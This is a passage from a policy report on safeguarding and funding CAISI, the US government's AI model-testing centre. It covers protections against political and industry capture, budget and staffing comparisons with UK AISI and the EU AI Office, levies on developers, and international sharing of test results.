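British ministers still control the institute. In February 2025 they changed its name and narrowed its remit, and on the same day they announced an agreement with Anthropic on the use of AI in public services. The department that runs the institute wants AI companies to invest in Britain, which gives it a reason to keep them happy.

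### A founding statute and fixed terms

A statute would prevent a president from abolishing the agency or changing its purpose by order alone. It would also give critics a clearer standard for judging capture. In ProMarket, Carpenter suggests asking whether special interests have moved policy away from what Congress wrote into law. Nobody can apply that test to CAISI yet, because no statute defines its purpose. The AI Security and Innovation Act, a bill the House science committee approved in June, would write the center's present role into law.

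A statute doesn't protect the agency's people from dismissal. In February 2025, when layoffs threatened the American institute, most of its staff were still on probation and therefore easy to dismiss (Fortune, 2025). That August the White House fired Susan Monarez, the Senate-confirmed director of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, less than a month after she took the job. A spokesman said she wasn't "aligned with" the president's agenda (Michigan Public, 2025).

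A fixed term protects an official only if the law also limits the grounds for dismissal and the courts enforce that limit. Members of the National Science Board, which oversees the National Science Foundation, serve six-year terms, according to the American Institute of Physics, but in April 2026 the White House removed all of them at once (Times Higher Education, *National Science Foundation's future in doubt after board cull*, 2026). A fixed term also doesn't stop a president from leaving the post empty. Congress could provide for a vacancy by having a senior career scientist automatically become acting head. It could also require the president to explain any dismissal in writing, which would not prevent a determined president from removing the director but would make it harder to do so quietly.

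### A duty to publish, and outside audit

A duty to publish would probably help more than a fixed term, because it protects against pressure from both companies and politicians. The law could give the agency 30 days after a model's release to publish which version it tested, its methods, and its results with their uncertainty. The director could leave out details that would help an attacker, but would have to send the full report to Congress. An administration that wanted to suppress a result would then have to break the law, rather than just quietly tell the agency not to publish it.

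OpenAI's plan would make the developer publish CAISI's findings, which is useful because officials couldn't then suppress a report just by silencing the agency. Joint tests with another country, like the one of Kimi K3, may also help, because a second government then holds the results. The publication requirement needs to come with a legal right of access, or a developer that expects a bad report can decline the test.

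Readers also need some assurance that the results are right, because outsiders can't repeat a secret test of a closed model. An auditor with clearance could rerun a sample of the agency's evaluations and check that nobody had changed the conclusions. Trump dismissed more than a dozen inspectors general, the departments' internal watchdogs, in January 2025, so the Government Accountability Office would be a safer auditor. It works for Congress, and the president can't fire its head. It would need to hire or borrow people who understand frontier models, preferably from outside the companies under test.

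### Limits on moving to industry

Officials who hope to work for an AI developer later have a reason to treat it leniently now. The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight* describes research that found former policymakers working for or advising major AI companies. Wei's interviewees disagreed about how much this mattered in early 2024, but several expected the problem to get worse once there were rules to interpret. One pointed out that few credible AI experts are both independent of the industry and unlikely to join it after government service.

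That shortage makes long bans unwise. If testers had to stay out of the industry for five years after leaving the agency, many of the best would never join, and those who did would have outdated knowledge by the time they could return to the industry. A better rule would forbid all staff to own shares in the companies they test and keep them away from a former employer's models for a year or two. A paid break before joining a developer could apply only to the few people who sign off on results or negotiate access.

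Clear rules would also have helped in the Burns case. It is reasonable to worry about an agency head who recently worked for a company the agency tests. But if Congress had already said which ties disqualify a candidate and which only require recusal from some cases, the White House would have found it harder to use a job at one disfavored company as a reason for removal.

### Separate enforcement, and a different home

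In the United States, CAISI tests models and other officials decide what to do about them. This makes capture less rewarding, since a company that wins over the testers still has to win over those officials. Moss and Carpenter cite economists who argue that collusion becomes more expensive when several regulators each hold part of the information. But they also cite the political scientist Nolan McCarty, whose work suggests that dividing a complex field this way can leave each agency with too little expertise and more dependent on the industry.

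Another weakness, exposed by the export controls on Mythos and Fable, is that officials who restrict models can ignore the officials who evaluate them. A law could require officials to get the agency's assessment before deciding, and to publish their reasons if they depart from it. In an emergency, they could publish the reasons a few days later. Courts would then have a record to review, and a company that thought officials had acted on a grudge could cite that record.

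The last safeguard is to move the agency out of a department that promotes the industry, as Congress did for nuclear power in 1974. The Commerce Department's mission is to create the conditions for economic growth, which can conflict with issuing a warning about a profitable American product. The AI Security and Innovation Act would order a study of moving CAISI out of NIST, either to another Commerce office or to a separate agency within the department. Transformer reported that some lawmakers have discussed the Departments of Energy, State and War as alternatives.

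Each of those has drawbacks. The Department of Energy has secure laboratories and nuclear expertise, but it also has an agreement with AI companies on supercomputing. The Department of War wants to use the models itself, and its dispute with Anthropic began over that use, so it would be a poor judge of the company's safety. Any of the three might keep more of the results secret. A fully independent agency would avoid these conflicts but would have to build the reputation for careful measurement that NIST already has. If the agency is only to test models, Congress could leave it at NIST and move its promotional work elsewhere.

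## What would it cost, and could governments staff it?

A public body able to test every leading frontier model thoroughly would probably cost the United States between $50 million and $150 million a year. That is several times what CAISI gets now, but at most about a sixth of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) budget. Staffing it would be harder than funding it, because AI companies pay qualified people far more than a government can.

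### Budgets and staff today

In the spending agreement for fiscal 2026, Congress set aside at least $55 million for NIST's AI research and up to $10 million for CAISI, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce, Justice and Science Bill*. Transformer puts CAISI's 2026 funding at about $15 million because it also counts a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from a federal fund for modernizing government technology. CAISI has only 20 to 30 full-time employees, according to the America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*. The institute, a think tank close to President Trump, favors a bigger CAISI, so support for expanding it isn't confined to his opponents.

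Transformer reported that UK AISI has almost six times as much money and more than three times as many staff. ABC News put the funding at eight times as much, apparently because it left out the loan. Both comparisons imply a British budget of $80 million to $90 million, which fits the £66 million a year that UK AISI says it receives.

The European Commission says its AI Office employs more than 125 people, but many of them write guidance, fund research or promote European AI instead of testing models. In 2025 the Office offered outside specialists contracts worth about €9 million to help it assess dangers such as hacking and loss of control.

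| Body | Money per year | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI | About $15 million | 20 to 30 |
| UK AISI | $80 million to $90 million | More than three times CAISI's |
| EU AI Office | No comparable figure for testing | More than 125, in all its roles |
| NRC | About $950 million | About 2,800 |

The NRC oversees fewer than 100 power reactors, along with hospitals and other users of radioactive material. An AI agency that only tested models would need far fewer staff than the NRC, but one that licensed them would need inspectors, lawyers and hearing officers as well as scientists.

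### What Congress might provide

Congress usually funds a program in two steps. It first authorizes a maximum amount and then appropriates the money, which may be less.

The AI Security and Innovation Act would authorize $20 million a year for CAISI from fiscal 2027 to 2032. The House science committee voted unanimously for the bill, Roll Call reported, but the chairman, Brian Babin, wanted a higher figure, and the bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called $20 million "insufficient". Obernolte offered an amendment to raise the amount to $100 million, then withdrew it. Transformer explains that a procedural rule stops bills from authorizing more than a ceiling set by the House Appropriations Committee, and that the ceiling was $20 million. Charlie Bullock, of the Institute for Law and AI, told Transformer that $20 million would let CAISI do roughly what it does now, a little better.

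The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a discussion draft (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026), proposes $100 million a year for fiscal 2027 to 2029. Part of that money would pay for work other than testing, because the draft gives CAISI's director 27 duties, including licensing private auditors, reading their reports and listing occupations that need AI training. The whole section would expire after three years, which would make the work less attractive to scientists who already have secure jobs.

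The draft's plan to override state laws all but ended its chances in this Congress, according to Transformer, and its sponsors turned to separate bills. One was the original FRONTIER Act, which Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, described as drawn from the larger draft.

The president's request for fiscal 2027 is higher than the House bill. Gates and Szakal (2026), in *NIST Budget Update*, told NIST's advisers that the request would raise CAISI's funding from $11 million to $28 million but cut NIST's laboratory programs from $844 million to $729 million. CAISI relies on those laboratories for expertise and on NIST for offices, so it could lose some of that support even as its own budget grows.

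| Proposal | Money for CAISI per year | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Security and Innovation Act | $20 million | Through committee in June, no House vote |
| President's request for fiscal 2027 | $28 million | Congress still negotiating |
| America First Policy Institute | $50 million to $100 million | Think tank proposal |
| Great American AI Act | $100 million | Discussion draft |

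The fiscal year began in October without a final budget. The Senate Appropriations Committee's bill summary, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, lists $1.1 billion for NIST as a whole but gives no figure for CAISI. Temporary funding runs out on December 11, and the amounts for research agencies are still unsettled, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*.

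### What the money buys

*A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a 2025 memo from the Federation of American Scientists, proposes a larger center, "CAISI+", and estimates that it would cost $67 million to $155 million a year to run and another $155 million to $275 million to set up. The center would recruit 80 to 150 technical staff. If the smaller budget goes with the smaller team, the center would cost $0.8 million to $1 million a year to run per technical employee, including computers, security and support staff.

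The budget below is an illustration for an agency of middling size. The prices are assumptions, but they show which items matter most.

| Item | Assumption | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 120 people at $350,000 each, with benefits and overhead | $42 million |
| Secure computing | 512 advanced chips at $2 an hour | $9 million |
| Other computing | Paid access to models, and ordinary cloud services | $10 million |
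| Secure buildings and clearances | Running costs only | $15 million |
| Human trials | Four at $2 million each | $8 million |
| Outside experts | 50 people for 30 days at $2,000 a day | $3 million |
| Total | | $87 million |

Almost half of the money goes to staff. Testing a model takes far less computing than training one, so computing costs less than people often suppose. The Federation cites research suggesting that 128 to 512 advanced chips would be enough for a secure testing cluster, whereas xAI built a training cluster of 200,000. Greater precision raises the cost. A fairly precise result on UK AISI's cyber range can take 8 billion tokens, which would cost $80,000 per model at $10 per million tokens.

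Most of the setup cost is for secure facilities. For the deepest tests, an agency needs a copy of the model's weights, which foreign intelligence services would want to steal. The Federation therefore wants a site that is cut off from other networks and built to withstand attacks by the most capable states. It cites a judgment by Gladstone AI, a consulting firm, that no existing data center or AI laboratory is secure enough. The government is also short of computing power for classified work. The America First Policy Institute reports that in 2025 the US military command for the Middle East acquired 28 advanced chips for a classified network, and that the command's chief data officer knew of nobody else in the Defense Department with as much classified computing power.

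An agency could avoid much of this expense by testing models on the developer's computers. But the developer could then watch the tests and might learn the questions. Officials also couldn't bring nuclear secrets into a company's building unless it met government rules. A sensible compromise would be to test most models at the company and build one small secure site, perhaps at an existing Energy Department laboratory, for the few tests that need classified data.

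Human trials get expensive when the effect is small. The number of volunteers needed in each group is roughly:

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the success rates without and with the model. The constant gives the trial an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference, at the usual 5 percent risk of a false alarm. If 20 percent of people succeed with the internet alone and 54 percent succeed with a model, the trial needs about 28 people in each group. If the model raises success only to 30 percent, it needs about 290 in each group. Paying 580 volunteers $50 an hour for a 40-hour week costs $1.2 million, excluding laboratory rental. An agency that could afford only small trials would miss an effect of this size, even though a 10-point rise in the share of people who can work with a dangerous virus would matter a great deal.

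### A levy on developers

Congress could charge the developers instead of taxpayers, for example through a levy of 0.1 percent on the revenue of the two largest specialist AI companies, Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to a securities filing that Fortune covered in November. That is $68 billion at an annual rate. The Wall Street Journal put OpenAI's annualized revenue at about $50 billion at the end of November, which brings the total to about $118 billion. The levy would therefore raise about $118 million a year, more than enough for the illustrative budget above and almost eight times CAISI's $15 million.

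The two revenue figures aren't quite comparable. Anthropic counts sales through its partners in full, and Axios reported in October that an earlier figure of $70 billion for OpenAI had used the same method. Using that $70 billion figure, the levy would raise about $138 million. If Congress instead took OpenAI's reported third-quarter revenue of $10 billion and multiplied it by four, the levy would raise $108 million.

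The period used to measure revenue makes a bigger difference. State laws on frontier AI use a company's revenue from the previous calendar year, and Anthropic has grown so fast that its past revenue is much lower than its current rate. The growth rates in Fortune's account imply that it took in about $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026, or about half of $68 billion. A levy on 2025 revenue would raise even less.

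Google and Meta also build frontier models, but most of their money comes from advertising. A levy of 0.1 percent on the total revenue of Google's parent company would raise about $400 million. A levy on AI revenue alone would be fairer, but officials would have to work out how much of the income from a search engine or an office program comes from AI, and the companies would have an incentive to argue for a low share.

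The Great American AI Act draft has a more careful fee design. It would let CAISI charge fees to licensed auditors and to frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue, but only enough to recover CAISI's costs. The money would go into a separate account that the director could spend without waiting for Congress. Auditors would probably pass their fees on to the companies they audit, which could include smaller developers that owe no fee themselves.

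Any such levy makes the agency depend on the companies it tests. With a fixed percentage, its budget would grow when the companies sold more AI and shrink when a bad test result hurt sales. In the example, two companies would supply all the money, so the agency would lose more than half of its income if Anthropic failed or moved abroad. Companies that pay for a service also tend to ask for something in return. Drug companies' fees, for example, came with deadlines for the FDA's reviews. Congress might also watch the agency's spending less closely if it no longer had to approve the money each year.

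Congress could reduce these risks by setting the agency's budget first and then dividing the cost among AI companies in proportion to their revenue. If the budget were $100 million, Anthropic would pay about $58 million and OpenAI about $42 million, and neither company's share would affect how much the agency could spend. Ordinary appropriations should still cover the core staff, so that a dispute over fees couldn't close the laboratory.

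### Why testers are hard to hire

Most American civil servants could earn no more than $195,200 in 2025, and the most senior officials on the executive scale no more than $250,600, according to the America First Policy Institute. It puts the median pay of software engineers at AI companies above $500,000. The Federation of American Scientists' proposal *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* reports that AI companies often pay new PhDs twice the ordinary federal cap, and pay senior researchers five times the cap (nearly $1 million) or more.

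Much of that pay comes as shares. An official who tests a company's models can't keep a large stake in the company, so a recruit from Anthropic or OpenAI may have to sell shares and give up any later gains. Shares in a private company can be hard to sell.

A tester who handles classified material also needs a security clearance, which often takes many months and normally requires American citizenship. The America First Policy Institute notes that most staff at AI developers are foreign nationals, so the citizenship requirement excludes many of the people who know the work best. Someone who joins for two years and waits eight months for a clearance can do classified work for only 16 months.

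Federal hiring is slow for other reasons, such as rigid rules for ranking candidates. The government has already exempted technical AI jobs from many of these rules until 2028. The institute thinks that attracting good candidates is now harder than choosing among them. NIST can also hire "critical technical experts" outside the normal rules, but the law limits it to 15 of them. In June, Obernolte proposed an amendment to lift the limit for the center's experts, but withdrew that one too.

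Turnover makes recruitment even harder. CAISI went months without a permanent director after July, and ABC News describes further departures from the center. A researcher who gives up $300,000 a year for public service will want to know who will run the center and whether it will keep publishing.

British experience suggests that pay isn't the only thing that attracts technical staff. UK AISI has advertised technical jobs at £65,000 to £145,000. The top of that range is close to the ordinary American cap, yet the institute says it has more than 100 technical staff. British technology salaries are generally lower, which must help. But staff also get early access to frontier models and colleagues who know the field, and the institute publishes its research. CAISI has some of the strongest technical people in Washington, according to Transformer, so it can attract them too when conditions are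 good.

### Ways to close the gap

#### Special pay and secondments

The simplest remedy is to pay more. Under the Great American AI Act draft, the Commerce Secretary could pay CAISI's scientists up to the vice president's salary, which is under $300,000. The draft would also remove the limit of 15 experts. Higher pay would help recruit people who are undecided, but the center's best-paid scientist would still earn much less than the median engineer at an AI company. Congress.wiki's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) summarizes a Senate bill that would extend NIST's power to hire critical experts through 2035.

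Agencies can already pay bonuses of up to 25 percent of salary, or 50 percent with permission from the government's personnel office. These do little for senior people, because total pay still can't exceed $250,600. The personnel office could lift that cap for selected jobs without waiting for Congress by declaring them critical.

Secondments let agencies borrow people whose careers are elsewhere. A long-standing federal program lets agencies take staff from universities, nonprofits and government-funded laboratories and share their salary costs. The Pentagon has a similar exchange with private companies, which the America First Policy Institute wants to extend to AI jobs across the government. The institute also proposes a reserve of technologists who would work for the government up to 130 days a year and keep their private jobs.

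A reserve like this could help an agency that wants to use AI in its offices. It suits a testing agency much less, because an engineer who spends 130 days a year examining OpenAI's unreleased models and the rest of the year working for a rival would learn secrets valuable to that rival. University staff are safer, though some consult for the companies. Borrowed staff also leave just as they become useful, so they should support a permanent team rather than replace it.

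The US Tech Force, which the Trump administration announced in December 2025, offers terms of one or two years in federal agencies to about 1,000 people at a time. It received more than 35,000 expressions of interest in its first month. Few of these people are likely to have experience with frontier models, but the response suggests that many engineers will consider public service if applying is easy.

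#### A laboratory run by a contractor

A federally funded research and development center is a laboratory that the government pays for and an outside organization runs, such as NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which the California Institute of Technology runs. Its staff aren't civil servants, so it can hire quickly and pay more. The government limits how much of a contractor's salary it will reimburse, but the limit is above $600,000, more than twice what the vice president earns.

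The Federation proposes a National AI Laboratory of this type for the Commerce Department. The smaller version would have dozens of researchers and support staff and cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. The Federation compares the full version to the Software Engineering Institute, which has about 700 staff and an annual budget of about $130 million. This comparison understates the laboratory's cost, because it implies about $186,000 per person for everything, including offices and computers. That is less than half of what a new doctoral graduate often earns at an AI company.

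Such a laboratory also takes time to create, because the department must show that no existing body meets the need, announce its plan and choose an operator. Recent examples took about 18 months. The department already sponsors a cybersecurity center, which it announced in April 2013 and signed the final contract for in September 2014. UK AISI's estimates imply that the cyber tasks models can handle would become several times longer during such a delay.

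The Federation also acknowledges that laboratories of this kind have drifted beyond their missions, and that critics have complained that agencies renew the operators' contracts without seriously considering alternatives. When the Energy Department tightened its oversight, people complained of micromanagement. An AI laboratory would have another weakness if its operator also did paid work for AI developers. Congress or the department should forbid such work in the contract.

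The department would also need its own experts to judge the contractor's work, so the laboratory couldn't replace CAISI. It would be best to raise pay and lift the hiring limit at CAISI now, which needs no new institution, and to start the small version of the laboratory at the same time. The full version could wait until the small one had recruited people whom the civil service couldn't.

### The cost to developers and users

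Official estimates of paperwork costs are low. When the Commerce Department proposed quarterly reports from frontier developers in 2024, it estimated that they would take all the companies together about 5,000 hours a year. At $200 an hour, that is $1 million. The European Commission's 2021 assessment of the AI Act estimated that compliance would cost roughly €6,000 to €7,000 for a typical high-risk system, plus up to €7,500 to verify it.

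Critics estimated much higher costs. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank skeptical of technology regulation, estimated in 2021 that the AI Act would cost Europe's economy €31 billion over five years. Researchers who had worked on the study behind the Commission's figures replied that the center had misused those figures, partly by assuming that the costs would fall on far more systems than the law covered. Neither side was estimating the cost of testing a frontier model, so these numbers are of little use in estimating what a national technical agency would cost.

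Delaying a model's release could cost a company far more than the staff time spent on government testing. Suppose a company assigns 20 engineers, each costing $1 million a year, to help government testers for four weeks. That costs roughly $1.5 million. Suppose the tests also delay the release by a month. If the company has $50 billion in annual revenue and expects the new model to raise sales by 10 percent, it loses about $417 million in sales, more than 250 times the cost of the engineers.

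The loss to the public is probably smaller than that, because customers can keep using the old model or buy a rival's. The company would also make some of the lost sales later. Still, an agency that saved $1 million by hiring fewer testers, and so delayed one major release by a week, would cost that company about $100 million.

Officials can avoid much of the delay by starting tests before the company finishes the model and repeating only the most important ones on the final version. The cost to users would then be small. If a company passed on the whole of a 0.1 percent levy, a $20 monthly subscription would rise by two cents.

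#### Duplicate tests

A developer that sells worldwide could face tests by CAISI, UK AISI and the EU AI Office, and an annual audit under Illinois law. If five governments each wanted two weeks with a model before release, testing in turn would delay the release by ten weeks. Testing at the same time would cut the delay to two weeks, but the company would need five teams to help the testers.

Some duplication between governments is worth paying for. American and British testers reached different estimates of how far DeepSeek V4 Pro lagged behind the best closed models, partly because the British testers looked only at hacking. An official who saw just one of the estimates would have been too sure of it. It is much less useful for five governments to ask for the same security documents in five formats.

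Medical device regulators reduce duplicate audits through the Medical Device Single Audit Program, in which one audit of a manufacturer's quality controls can serve the regulators of the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and Brazil. The auditor checks the company against all five countries' rules in one visit, and each country keeps its own rules and makes its own decisions. AI agencies could do the same for governance audits without first agreeing on how much risk to accept.

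### What countries can share

The largest savings come from sharing tests. Suppose a good set of biology and cyber tests costs $5 million to develop and $200,000 to run on each model, and five governments want results for the same ten models each year. If they work separately, they spend a total of $35 million in the first year. If they develop one set together and run it once on each model, they spend $7 million plus the cost of coordination. Many governments already save on software by using UK AISI's free toolkit.

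The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science is the main forum for this work. Its members have run several joint exercises on models and AI agents. In one, institutes tested the same models in ten languages, including Japanese, Swahili and Telugu. Each country could supply native speakers who noticed faults that an American team would have missed. The members also found that small differences in settings could change a model's results, so they have to agree on detailed methods before they can rely on one another's scores.

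The closest partnership is between the United States and Britain. In April 2024 they signed a memorandum of understanding on testing and research, and later that year their institutes jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. The agreement survived the change of president, and the institutes jointly tested Kimi K3 in July 2026. But the partners are no longer equal. Transformer judges that the British have been better at the shared work, so the United States, where most of the leading developers are based, may be relying on a foreign government to find faults in those developers' models.

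Secrecy limits how far such sharing can go. American law restricts sharing nuclear weapons data even with allies, although Britain has had a special agreement since 1958. Test questions about pathogens or unpatched software lose their value and become dangerous if any one of ten partners leaks them. The unpublished American framework for voluntary testing may also limit what developers can show other governments.

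Commercial rivalry is the other limit. CAISI's task of defending American companies against foreign rules puts it in conflict with the European AI Office, and the America First Policy Institute wants CAISI to use its measurements to fight the EU's AI Act. A developer that frankly tells CAISI about a model's weaknesses won't want the information to reach officials in Brussels who can fine the company. The Great American AI Act draft would forbid CAISI to publish companies' information without their consent, and would stop any American government from using that information to regulate them. But the clause doesn't mention foreign governments, so companies would have to rely on CAISI's discretion.

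These limits affect some kinds of sharing more than others. Methods, software and ordinary benchmarks can go to every member of the network, because they reveal little about any company. Results for a particular model could go to governments that promise to ask the developer for the evidence again before using the results for enforcement. The most dangerous test questions should stay with the few countries that already exchange military secrets. Smaller countries would then have to trust conclusions they couldn't check, but most of them can't afford to do that testing anyway.
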